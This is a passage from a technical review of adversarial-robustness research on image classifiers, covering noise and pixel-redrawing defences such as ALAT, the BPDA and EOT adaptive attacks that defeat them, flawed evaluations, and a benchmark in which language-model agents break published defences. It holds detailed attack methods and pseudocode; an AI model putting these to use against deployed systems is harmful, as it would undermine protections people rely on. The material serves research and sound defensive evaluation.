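The results give some support to this second explanation. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained network by less than a point, but lowered the mean accuracy for fixed noise by almost six, so PGD was evidently still finding new failures when it stopped. On MNIST, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 99.49%, the same as the clean accuracy. This was higher than both the 98.89% under one-step FGSM and the 98.40% that the networks kept when the attacker transferred PGD examples from other copies. An attacker with full access can always use a transferred example, so a working white-box attack should do at least as well as transfer, and the 99.49% is probably the result of a failed attack.

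Fixed draws also made the outcome depend heavily on luck. The accuracy of the five CIFAR-10 networks under 100-step PGD had a standard deviation of 11.16 points, and the best network reached 51.92%. Chernyak and colleagues compare this best network with an adversarially trained one and find it more robust, but the average network is about four points less robust than the adversarially trained one. A developer can identify the best of the five only by attacking all of them, so the procedure as a whole is no longer free of attacks.

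The choice of interval also depends on attacks, since Chernyak and colleagues set the width for their colour-image experiments at twice the budget of the most successful FGSM and PGD attacks. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, ±8/255 gave better results than ±16/255, and ±32/255 hurt both clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under 100-step PGD rose from 7.77% with one fixed draw to 21.77% with five and 40.76% with ten. But each draw adds another copy of the training set. Chernyak and colleagues say the method takes as much computation in total as ordinary adversarial training, so it saves none at the setting where its results look good.

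### ALAT, step by step

The grid construction appeared in 2019 under the name Pixel Redrawn. Ho, Lee and Kang (2022), in *Attack-less adversarial training for a robust adversarial defense*, called their version Attack-Less Adversarial Training, or ALAT. The same three researchers hold a US patent, *Attack-less adversarial training for robust adversarial defense* (2023), which describes the procedure in detail:

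1. Divide the brightness range $[0, 255]$ into $k$ cells of about equal width. With $k = 5$, the cells are $[0, 51]$, $[52, 102]$, $[103, 153]$, $[154, 204]$ and $[205, 255]$.
2. Pick pixels at random from the training images and pair each with the number of its cell. A pixel of 38 gives the pair (38, 1), and a pixel of 113 gives (113, 3). Train a small model on these pairs to predict the cell from the pixel value.
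3. Run every pixel of an image through the small model. For a pixel of 75, the model should answer 2.
4. Look up that cell, $[52, 102]$, and draw a new value from it at random, say 85. Put 85 where the 75 was, and do the same for every other pixel.
5. Train the classifier on the redrawn image, with the original label. The classifier in the patent is a small network with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer.

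The small model in step 2 learns a mapping that a lookup table could compute exactly, so it differs from a table only where it makes mistakes, presumably near the cell edges. The patent also describes a version with 20 such models, in which the system picks one at random for each pixel, and reports higher accuracy for it. If all 20 had learned the cells perfectly, they would give the same outputs, so any real gain must come from their errors.

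Redrawing can change a pixel from 52 to 102, a shift of 50 levels, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows an attacker only 8. ALAT therefore trains on very coarse images rather than on points from the attacker's box. Each redrawn pixel shows only which of $k$ cells the original value was in, plus some noise.

Ho and colleagues argue that because the method needs no attack during training, it should also defend against new attacks. ALAT's training is attack-agnostic, but whether the defence works against new attacks has to be judged from the experiments below. The grid does give a small guarantee that the patent doesn't mention. If the cell lookup is exact and an attack leaves every pixel in its original cell, the redrawn image has exactly the same distribution as before, so the attack gains nothing, whatever algorithm found it. The guarantee no longer holds if the attack moves any pixel into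 another cell, which an attacker is free to do.

### Four attackers

Ho and colleagues tested ALAT on MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing, in the same format as MNIST), and on CIFAR-10 in colour and in greyscale. The ALAT step can run at test time too, so that the system redraws each incoming image before the classifier sees it. The patent separates the possibilities into four cases:

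| Case | What the attacker knows | Does the system redraw test images? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The classifier only | Yes |
| B | The classifier only | No |
| C | The classifier and the ALAT model | No |
| D | The classifier and the ALAT model | Yes |

In case A, the attacker prepares an image for one system and sends it to another. Case B is a cleaner test of training because the attacker knows everything in use, although it looks weaker because nothing redraws the image. Case C is odd because the attacker allows for a step that the system leaves out. Only case D's attacker knows the complete defence. The patent calls cases C and D impractical and omits them from its main table of results. It separately reports that accuracy stayed close to case A's under BPDA and EOT, two techniques for attacking defences of this kind.

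The attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM, essentially PGD without the random start), the momentum iterative method (MIM, which also carries over part of each previous step), and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that works. The first three had a budget of 77/255 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets. Ho and colleagues built their released code on CleverHans, a public library of attacks and defences. With $k = 3$, the results were as follows:

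| Dataset | No attack | A: BIM | A: MIM | A: Carlini–Wagner | B: BIM | B: MIM | B: Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.71% | 98.29% | 96.86% | 98.53% | 79.30% | 75.04% | 66.24% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.63% | 84.35% | 83.67% | 84.50% | 72.71% | 68.15% | 10.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.01% | 35.34% | 30.40% | 46.67% | 21.04% | 19.05% | 17.28% |

The high accuracy in case A on the two greyscale datasets depends heavily on the attacker not knowing about the redrawing, as the Carlini–Wagner results show. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under this attack was 84.50% in case A and 10.48% in case B. The attack makes the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and redrawing the pixels undoes most such changes. Without the redrawing, nearly all of them worked. The good score in case A therefore came from the redrawing and not from what the classifier had learned. Carlini–Wagner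 has no fixed budget, so the 10.48% doesn't show that the classifier fails within 8/255.

The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that the case A attacks were poorly aimed. Accuracy was 35.34% under the iterated BIM attack and 33.44% under the single-step FGSM attack, so the iterated attack did less damage. In case B, BIM did more damage, as is usual, leaving 21.04% accuracy compared with 22.65% under FGSM. In case A, FGSM's full-budget step pushes more pixels across cell edges, while BIM's extra steps refine a pattern that never reaches the classifier intact.

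The training did provide some protection. Case B accuracy on MNIST was 75.04% under MIM at a large budget, and 87.87% under FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues' noise-trained networks classified only about one image in ten correctly under FGSM at a slightly smaller budget. The networks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the width of the intervals may partly explain the gap. A black pixel has the value 0, and with $k = 3$ its redrawn values run from 0 to 85, which covers every change an attacker with a budget of 77 can make to it.

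### What the number of cells changes

The same arithmetic explains most of the MNIST result in case A. With $k = 3$, the cells are about 85 levels wide and the budget is 77. An attacker can raise a black pixel to at most 77, which is still in the lowest cell, and lower a white pixel from 255 to 178, which is still in the highest. MNIST digits are mostly pure black and pure white, so very few pixels can change cells. With $k = 4$, the cells are 64 levels wide, so black pixels can move into the next cell. Accuracy under MIM falls from 96.86% with $k = 3$ to 70.00% with $k = 4$ and 59.13% with $k = 10$. Randomness has little to do with the result at $k = 3$, because rounding every pixel to black or white would erase the same changes.

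Pixel values in CIFAR-10 images span the whole range, so some are always near the edge of a cell. The third column below gives the share of the 256 possible values that an attacker with a budget of 8 can push into another cell.

| $k$ | Approximate cell width | Values that can change cell | Clean | Case A, BIM | Case B, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85 | 12.5% | 52.01% | 35.34% | 21.04% |
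| 4 | 64 | 18.8% | 57.64% | 28.72% | 20.72% |
| 10 | 26 | 56.3% | 59.18% | 19.72% | 18.68% |

As the cells shrink, clean accuracy rises because the images keep more detail, and case A accuracy falls because more pixels can cross into another cell. At $k = 10$, case A accuracy is only about one percentage point higher than case B, so redrawing the test image barely helps. Case B accuracy hardly changes with $k$. Most of ALAT's apparent robustness on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from the coarse grid at test time, which also lowers clean accuracy.

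Ho and colleagues count 19 wins for $k = 3$ in the table's comparisons, 15 for $k = 4$ and 2 for $k = 10$, and conclude that $k = 3$ is best. In the printed figures, however, $k = 3$ wins 17 comparisons, $k = 4$ wins 16 and $k = 10$ wins 2, with one tie. $k = 4$ wins every comparison on Fashion-MNIST. A developer's choice of $k$ determines how large a change the grid can absorb. This is much like choosing a perturbation budget, except that protection is greatest for a pixel in the middle of its cell and falls to none at the edge.

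### Were the comparisons fair?

The comparison with uniform noise was not fair, because the noise removed more information than ALAT does. Ho and colleagues scaled the pixels to run from 0 to 1, added noise from $U(-1, +1)$, and clipped the result back to the range. A pixel with value $v$ becomes black with probability $(1-v)/2$ and white with probability $v/2$, so it becomes one or the other half the time, whatever $v$ is. Otherwise, its new value is uniform over the whole range and independent of $v$. On average, then, half the pixels in a noisy image carry no information about their original values, and the rest are pure black or white. By contrast, ALAT with $k = 3$ always keeps a correctly assigned pixel in the correct third of the range.

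According to the patent, people can recognise the ALAT images but not the noisy ones, and the noise makes correct classification difficult. A sensible baseline would have been $U(-1/6, +1/6)$, a centred interval as wide as a cell with $k = 3$ and one-sixth as wide as the noise Ho and colleagues used. They tried noise during training, during testing and during both. They report that ALAT did better than noise during training alone and noise during both, but make no such claim about noise during testing alone.

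Ho and colleagues reasonably trained the adversarial training baseline on MIM, because a network trained on a weak attack such as FGSM would have been too easy to beat. They report that ALAT performed better in most cases. But the comparison favours ALAT in case A, where the attacker has the classifier's parameters but lacks the step that, on the evidence above, provides most of the defence. An adversarially trained classifier has no other parts, so an attacker with its parameters knows the whole system. A fair comparison would give the attacker full knowledge of both systems, as in case B or case D.

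The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that any advantage is small. With $k = 3$, the ALAT system labels 52.01% of clean images correctly, about the same as the 48% to 51% that the moderate-sized networks in Sournac and colleagues' benchmark label correctly under AutoAttack. The patent's tiny classifier explains part of ALAT's weaker performance, but measuring how much would require training the same network with both methods.

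### Noise inside the network

More recent work mostly adds noise to the network's internal values instead of to the pixels. Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues (2023), in *May the Noise be with you*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the first layer during training and remove it before use. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it isn't drawn from an interval, but the aim is the same as ALAT's, to get the benefit of adversarial training without adversarial examples.

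They also avoid drawing samples. Their method tracks the mean and variance of the noise from layer to layer, treating the result as Gaussian throughout, which is an approximation because the network's nonlinear units distort it. Each class $i$ then has an output with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. If $k$ now stands for the correct class, its probability of beating a rival $i$ is

$$P(Y_k > Y_i) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_k - \mu_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2 + \sigma_i^2}}\right),$$

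where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The training loss combines an ordinary squared error with a reward for making these probabilities high.

Suppose the correct class's mean output is 1 higher than a rival's. If each output has a standard deviation of 0.5, the correct class scores higher 92% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1, that falls to 76%, and the network has to double the margin to get back to 92%. More noise therefore requires a wider margin between the outputs, but it is less clear whether it also moves the decision boundary away from the images. In the approximation that Arous and colleagues describe, the variances don't depend on the weights, so a network could widen the margin just by scaling up its outputs, limited only by the squared-error term.

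Arous and colleagues tested the method with PGD and FGSM on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that networks trained with more noise were more robust. The finished network contains no randomness, so PGD could follow its true gradients, which makes this a better-designed test than ALAT's case A. Clean accuracy fell as the noise increased, much as it does in adversarial training when the perturbation budget grows. They also learned $\sigma$ during training, expecting that it might fall to zero, but it settled at 0.7 after starting at 1.9.

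In their abstract, they describe the robustness as "empirically similar" to that of adversarial training. But the experiment that includes both methods plots only clean accuracy on MNIST, and they write that they did not intend it as a quantitative comparison. The similarity of the two curves doesn't establish that the networks are equally hard to fool.

Two papers from June 2026 make more cautious claims. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) combines noise with a filter that smooths an image while keeping its edges sharp, and argues that the two help against different kinds of attack. With noise alone, its networks scored 87.4% on clean ImageNet10 images and between 36.1% and 45.3% under four attacks.

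*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) includes the direct comparison that the earlier noise papers lacked. Its method injects structured noise, in which the random changes to different units are correlated. Against strong attacks, this gave more robustness than adding Gaussian noise to the training images. Independent noise did better in the first convolutional layer against weak and moderate attacks, while correlated noise was best in later layers. Standard adversarial training with PGD gave more robustness to adversarial attacks than structured noise did, but its advantage shrank when a smaller share of the training data was adversarial.

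## Adaptive attacks on randomised and discretised inputs

ALAT's best scores came from tests where the attacker knew the classifier but not the redrawing step in front of it. An adaptive attacker knows about both. Redrawing makes gradient attacks harder because it rounds each pixel to a cell and then replaces it with a random value, but researchers had published ways around both the rounding and the randomness before the first version of ALAT appeared in 2019.

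### Why the gradient goes missing

Suppose the system passes each pixel $x_i$ through a function $g$ before the network receives it. Write $z = g(x)$ for the resulting image and $L(z)$ for the network's loss on it, given the correct label. By the chain rule, the slope that the attacker needs is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} L(g(x)) = g'(x_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} .$$

If $g$ rounds the pixel, it is a step function, so $g'(x_i) = 0$ except at the jumps. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to $x_i$ is then also zero, whatever the network does. FGSM and PGD move each pixel according to the sign of this gradient, so they leave it unchanged. The mislabelled images still exist, but the attacker can't find them in the usual way, by following the gradient.

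When a defence randomises the input, an attacker can still compute a gradient, but it is unreliable because it shows how to fool the network on one random draw, and the system makes a new draw when it classifies the image.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call both effects obfuscated gradients. Rounding produces "shattered" gradients, which are missing or wrong, and test-time randomness produces "stochastic" ones. They also describe a third kind, gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations. Centred uniform noise gives only stochastic gradients, because $x_i + u_i$ has a slope of 1 in $x_i$. ALAT's grid gives both shattered and stochastic gradients.

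### BPDA and EOT

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) deals with the missing slope. The attacker runs the real function $g$ forwards, but uses the slope of a similar smooth function $h$ when computing the gradient backwards:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} L(g(x)) \;\approx\; h'(x_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\bigg|_{z=g(x)} .$$

Preprocessing usually keeps an image recognisable, so $g(x)$ is close to $x$, and the simplest choice is $h(x) = x$, which has a slope of 1.

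```
x' = x
repeat T times:
    z  = g(x')                              (the real rounding)
    v  = gradient of L at z
    v  = v × h'(x')                         (slope of the smooth stand-in)
    x' = clip(x' + α · sign(v)) to the box around x
```

For example, ALAT with five cells places a pixel of 100 in the cell $[52, 102]$. If a brighter redrawn pixel would raise the loss, PGD with the exact slope still never moves the pixel. With BPDA and a budget of 8, the attack raises it to 108, which is in the next cell. The attack also raises pixels that can't reach the next cell, but $\ell_\infty$ limits each pixel separately, so these changes don't reduce how far it can move the others.

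The forward pass has to use the real function. Athalye and colleagues found that attacks using the smooth version in both the forward and backward passes were completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another.

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If $t$ is a random transformation of the input, the attacker tries to raise the average loss over all the draws that the system might make. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a sample of $n$ fresh draws gives an estimate:

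$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(t_j(x)) .$$

```
x' = x
repeat T times:
    v = 0
    repeat n times:
        draw a fresh transformation t
        v = v + gradient of L(t(x')) with respect to x'
    x' = clip(x' + α · sign(v / n)) to the box around x
```

An attack on ALAT needs BPDA inside the EOT loop. For each random draw, the attacker runs the actual cell lookup and pixel resampling in the forward pass, then treats their derivative as 1 in the backward pass.

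### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that were claimed, but not proved, to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two were PGD adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and a variant of adversarial training that kept 15% at 0.015. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for either.

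Of the defences in the set, thermometer encoding most resembles a grid of intervals. It replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the pixel exceeds, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.031, and 80% when they combined it with adversarial training. They also reported that adversarial images made on a different network reduced the 80% to 67%, so their white-box attack was weaker than a transfer attack.

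Athalye and colleagues applied BPDA by replacing each threshold with a ramp in the backward pass. Under this attack, a model with the encoding alone kept 1% accuracy at half the budget and 0% at the full budget. A model that combined the encoding with adversarial training kept 30%, less than a model with adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the combined model on a weak attack, so it hadn't learned to resist a stronger one.

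Random resizing and padding rescales a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width from 299 to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel square and fills the remaining space with black. This gives about 12,500 combinations of size and position. The designers' strongest attack used a few fixed combinations and reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images that the network had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on many more combinations as "computationally impossible".

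EOT can estimate the average gradient from a small random sample at each step, so it doesn't need to try every combination. With a perturbation budget of 0.031, it reduced accuracy to 0.0% and produced the attacker's chosen label every time. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image on all ten random draws.

BPDA with $h(x) = x$ was also enough to defeat simple bit-depth reduction, which rounds each pixel to one of a smaller set of brightness levels. This rounding is very close to ALAT's cell lookup without the random draw.

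### Adaptive tests that were too weak

By 2020, almost all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test, but passing such a test can be weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen of these defences. One was an ensemble of networks trained to disagree, with a reported accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. Tripling the attack's step size lowered the accuracy to 26%, and increasing the number of iterations from ten to 250 lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack from three random starting points lowered it to 7%. Another kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, eventually reduced it to 0%.

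Another of the thirteen, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks, two of which round their weights and internal values to between 2 and 4 bits. Its designers had already used a BPDA-style gradient when testing it. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' outputs and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average. This reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, whereas the designers had reported 13.5% at the much larger budget of 0.1.

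A defence based on error-correcting codes had a reported accuracy of 57% at a perturbation budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The 40% is impossible against a working attack, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then beat random guessing. The original attack failed because its loss was numerically unstable, and a repaired attack reduced accuracy to less than 5% at 0.031.

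### Re-examining ALAT's tests

The patent *Attack-less adversarial training for robust adversarial defense* describes tests with BPDA and EOT and concludes that ALAT resists both without creating obfuscated gradients. This is hard to reconcile with another passage, where the inventors attribute the large distortions in their fully informed attacks to the difficulty of differentiating the random step.

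Their BPDA test redraws the image $X$ once, to give $X^{\text{alat}}$. It then attacks that image and subtracts the noise that the redrawing had added:

$$\hat{X} = \mathrm{Clip}\big(A(F, X^{\text{alat}}) - (X^{\text{alat}} - X)\big).$$

Here $A(F, \cdot)$ is an ordinary attack on the classifier $F$. For a one-step attack, this amounts to BPDA with a slope of 1 and a single draw. For an iterated attack, it is weaker than BPDA because the later steps do not pass through the cells again. Suppose a pixel of 100 is redrawn as 60. The attack raises the 60 to 68, and subtracting the noise of −40 gives 108. The attack was computed for a network input of 68, but the real system will draw a value between 103 and 153.

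The patent's EOT test redraws the image ten times, averages the ten images, and attacks the average, whereas EOT averages gradients, which can give the opposite result. Suppose the loss falls as a certain pixel brightens from 70 to 84, and rises at the same rate as it brightens elsewhere. For a pixel in $[52, 102]$, 72% of draws land where the loss is rising, so EOT makes the pixel brighter. But the average of ten draws is usually close to 77, where the loss is falling, so the patent's method makes the pixel darker. The two methods agree if the network is linear, and the patent approximates it as $WX + B$, but a real convolutional network isn't linear. Averaging ten images also removes about two thirds of the noise, so the attack works on a much smoother image than those the system classifies.

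Accuracy in both tests was close to that in case A, which is evidence that ALAT withstands perturbations fitted to one redrawn image or to one averaged image. It doesn't establish how ALAT would perform against an attack that makes fresh draws at every step and averages their gradients. The conclusion about obfuscated gradients needs a test against that attack.

The inventors also left the fully informed attacker out of two later experiments, on using 20 cell models and on choosing the number of cells, because they considered that attacker impractical. Their preference for three cells is therefore based on tests against attackers who don't know the cells exist. But an attacker could learn about the cells from the public patent, and the code that Ho and colleagues released has a setting for the fully informed attacker.

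If the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image are evenly spread, such an attacker could move about 384 of them (12.5%) into a different cell with $k = 3$ and a budget of 8. Each move shifts that value's average after redrawing by about a third of the brightness range, so the total change could be about 128 on the 0-to-1 scale. That is more than ten times the $\ell_1$ budget of 12 discussed earlier, under which networks trained on the box kept only about 5% accuracy. The comparison is rough, because ALAT's classifier saw coarse images in training and those networks didn't. The defence might well hold on MNIST with $k = 3$, because so few of its pixels can change cell.

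No one seems to have published an independent re-evaluation of ALAT. BPDA reduced the accuracy of simple rounding and thermometer encoding to zero on colour images, so ALAT's CIFAR-10 accuracy for case A would probably fall well below the reported figures under a full attack.

### Attacks prepared for the wrong perturbation

An attacker may not need to know which perturbation the defender uses. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) compared several perturbations that a defender could apply to an image before classification. Against an attacker who didn't expect any defence, all of them restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 85%. The amount of distortion mattered much more than whether it came from random noise, rounding or compression.

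They then prepared images to beat one perturbation and tested them against the others. The table shows the accuracy a ResNet-18 kept on CIFAR-10 with each defence. Colour-depth reduction rounds pixels to fewer levels, and Laplace noise has more extreme values than Gaussian noise.

| Attacker prepares for | Colour-depth reduction | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
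| No attack | 93.01% | 92.53% | 91.60% | 91.35% |
| Colour-depth reduction | 0.70% | 47.30% | 60.45% | 62.35% |
| Gaussian noise | 48.70% | 51.50% | 61.75% | 60.15% |
| Uniform noise | 30.30% | 30.15% | 48.05% | 51.55% |
| Laplace noise | 23.35% | 23.80% | 39.15% | 46.70% |

With rounded inputs, the classifier lost almost all its accuracy against an attacker who expected rounding. With uniform noise, it kept 48.05% accuracy against an attacker who expected uniform noise, but only 39.15% against one who wrongly expected Laplace noise. An attack that has to survive heavy noise pushes the image further past the decision boundary, so it also tends to survive other perturbations. These attackers could adapt only once, and with unlimited adaptive steps the Laplace attack reduced accuracy to zero.

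The networks in the table were not trained on the perturbations. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that without such training, perturbations offer almost no robustness to adaptive attacks. They had more success with RobustNet, which adds noise before every convolutional layer during training and testing. Averaging over ten draws with EOT reduced RobustNet's accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and further draws had little effect. ALAT does train on its own redrawn images, so we can't tell from the table alone how it would perform.

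### What training on the noise gives up

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues argue in their 2022 conference paper *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that this training removes much of the protection. If a classifier gives the same answer for every random transformation of an image, the transformations don't hinder the attacker. The defender wants the classifier to ignore the transformations on clean images but needs them to disrupt attacks.

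They illustrate this with a single feature. One class is centred on +1 and the other on −1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier goes by the sign. The defence adds Gaussian noise with a mean of 1 and a variance of $\sigma^2$. Training on the noisy data then moves the boundary from 0 to 1. For an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$, the share of correct answers that survive is

$$\frac{\Phi(1-\varepsilon)}{\Phi(1)} \ \text{without the defence, and} \quad \frac{\Phi\big((1-\varepsilon)/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}\big)}{\Phi\big(1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}\big)} \ \text{after training on the noise.}$$

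With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, the formulas give these figures:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive | All inputs answered correctly under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, no training on it | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, with training on it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote over many noisy copies | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

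The middle column shows robustness as Gao and colleagues measure it. By that measure, noise helps at first, but the benefit shrinks as the defender recovers clean accuracy, and disappears when the vote is large enough. By the measure in the last column, which counts all inputs, noise never helps, because it loses more correct answers than it protects. Real images are much more complicated, but Gao and colleagues also saw robustness fall on them after fine-tuning the networks on the defence's output.

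They also reran earlier attacks on five randomised defences, this time without EOT. An earlier attack had broken random resizing and padding using 1,000 steps with 30 draws per step, or 30,000 gradients. PGD with one draw per step succeeded every time with only 200 gradients. Success rates against the other four defences were between 96.1% and 100%. PGD makes a fresh draw at each step, so a long run of small steps averages over the randomness even without EOT. An attack on one fixed redrawn image, like the one in the ALAT patent, does not average over the randomness.

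### Does surviving BPDA mean anything?

Defenders have responded by making their preprocessing harder to approximate. Some have designed operations that are random, non-differentiable and far from the identity, hoping to defeat both BPDA and EOT. The best-known attempt, Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), applies a random sequence of transformations to each image. According to CleverHans' *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), BaRT took three years to break.

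The original evaluation of BaRT used BPDA, with small neural networks imitating the transformations. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and tried other approximations on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255. BaRT's clean accuracy was 88.10%. BPDA with the imitation networks reduced accuracy to 52.32%, while treating every transformation as the identity reduced it to 36.49%. Using exact gradients wherever they existed, and BPDA for the rest, reduced it to 25.24%.

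The elaborate version of BPDA was therefore the weakest of the three attacks. One likely reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, while a crop can move content much further across a 224-pixel image. BPDA may therefore fail against a defence only because it used a poor approximation of that defence.

Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this kind they could, using only differentiable transformations and an automated search for the best settings. Their new attack reduces the variation between gradient estimates. It averages the network's raw class scores over the draws before computing the loss, gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and combines several kinds of momentum. On Imagenette, accuracy was 70.79% under the standard EOT attack and 6.34%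 under the new one.

AutoAttack combined with EOT left accuracy at 85.46%, so a developer who relied on the usual benchmark would have reported that the classifier was almost unaffected. AutoAttack usually stops after a single misclassification, which may be due to chance when the classifier is randomised.

| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
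|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.41% | 0.00% | 95.10% | 0.00% |
| PGD adversarial training | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |
| TRADES | 87.43% | 33.19% | 81.26% | 46.89% |
| Random transformations | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |

On CIFAR-10, random transformations seem to provide some robustness, though less than adversarial training at about the same clean accuracy. Combining the two methods didn't beat adversarial training alone. The new attack needs over a thousand steps to reach full strength on Imagenette, but Sitawarin and colleagues could run only 50 during training, so they trained the network on weak adversarial examples.

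### Attackers who can only send queries

The best evidence for these defences concerns black-box attackers, who typically make a small random change to the input, compare the new confidence score with the old one, and keep the change if it helped. Noise in the scores makes this comparison unreliable.

Suppose a change to an image would lower the score for the correct class by 0.02, but noise gives each reading of the score a standard deviation of 0.1. If the attacker reads the score once before the change and once after, the second reading will be lower only 56% of the time. Averaging ten readings of each version of the image raises this to 67%, and averaging 50 raises it to 84%. But every reading is another query, and the system's operator may charge for queries or notice an unusual number of them.

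Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025), in *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, tested random input transformations against Square, the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack. The usual benchmark defence, adding Gaussian noise to each incoming image, kept 53.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 18.1% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Random cropping and resizing beat this by 9.4 points on ImageNet when the attacker had 100,000 queries and averaged over ten draws. On CIFAR-10, the best alternative, random rotation, gained only 0.9 points.

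Ali and colleagues found that Gaussian noise was a significantly weaker defence when the attacker averaged 50 draws, although earlier work had suggested that averaging more than ten would hardly help the attacker. In that test, on a ResNet-18, random rotation and random cropping outperformed Gaussian noise by 4.6 and 3.5 points respectively. The advantage grew to about 16 points on ImageNet when the attacker continued past the first misclassification to find images that the network misclassified with high confidence.

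Randomness makes query attacks harder, which could be useful for a service that keeps its network private and limits queries. But a failed query attack is weaker evidence of robustness against attackers who can steal or copy the network and run white-box attacks on it. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that a query attack that follows the decision boundary failed against RobustNet because the boundary kept moving at random, even though white-box attacks still lowered RobustNet's accuracy.

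### Automating the attacks

Breaking a published defence has mostly been specialist work. Carlini, who worked on several of the studies above, says he has broken more than 30 published defences. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy worked against all thirteen of their targets.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this work. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 tidied-up versions from a course on testing robustness. An AI agent received the code for each defence and 1,000 images to attack within a fixed budget. It succeeded if it reduced accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy.

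In March 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13, but did best on the research code, where it broke 11 of 51 defences. Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four stages to see where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck. It got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients through 22, and produced working FGSM attacks on 13 and PGD attacks on 11. When a defence had obfuscated gradients that pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the right fix. Old software was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow.

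Those figures are now more than a year and a half old, and AI agents have since become much better at long programming tasks. The attempts also cost only \$0.51 to \$3.74 per defence. A developer shouldn't assume that an obscure defence is safe just because no expert has attacked it.

Stronger attacks have not yet led to a generally satisfactory defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026) finds that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed systems that handle several kinds of input. Adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks but scales poorly to larger models.

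### Checks for an evaluation

Varying the perturbation budget catches some broken attacks, as it did with the error-correcting codes. For a defence that rounds or redraws its inputs, a sound evaluation also needs the following:

1. **A full description of the attacker's knowledge.** The attacker should know the network, the cells or noise width, and the distribution of the draws, but not the values that the system will draw. The developer should also specify whether the system decides from one draw, an average or a vote.
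2. **An attack on the whole system.** Every gradient should pass through the preprocessing. The tester should use exact slopes where they exist and try more than one approximation where they don't, including the identity.
3. **Fresh draws at every step.** The tester should average gradients or raw class scores, not images, and should also try a long run of small steps with one draw each.
4. **Proof that the attack has converged.** Accuracy should stop falling as the tester adds steps, draws and random restarts. Sitawarin and colleagues needed over a thousand steps, so the ten or 20 common in tests of ordinary networks may be far too few.
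5. **A loss that matches the goal.** A higher loss should mean that the attack is closer to changing the system's final answer. Tramèr and colleagues found several defences whose designers had used a loss without this property, so that even a perfect search could have failed.
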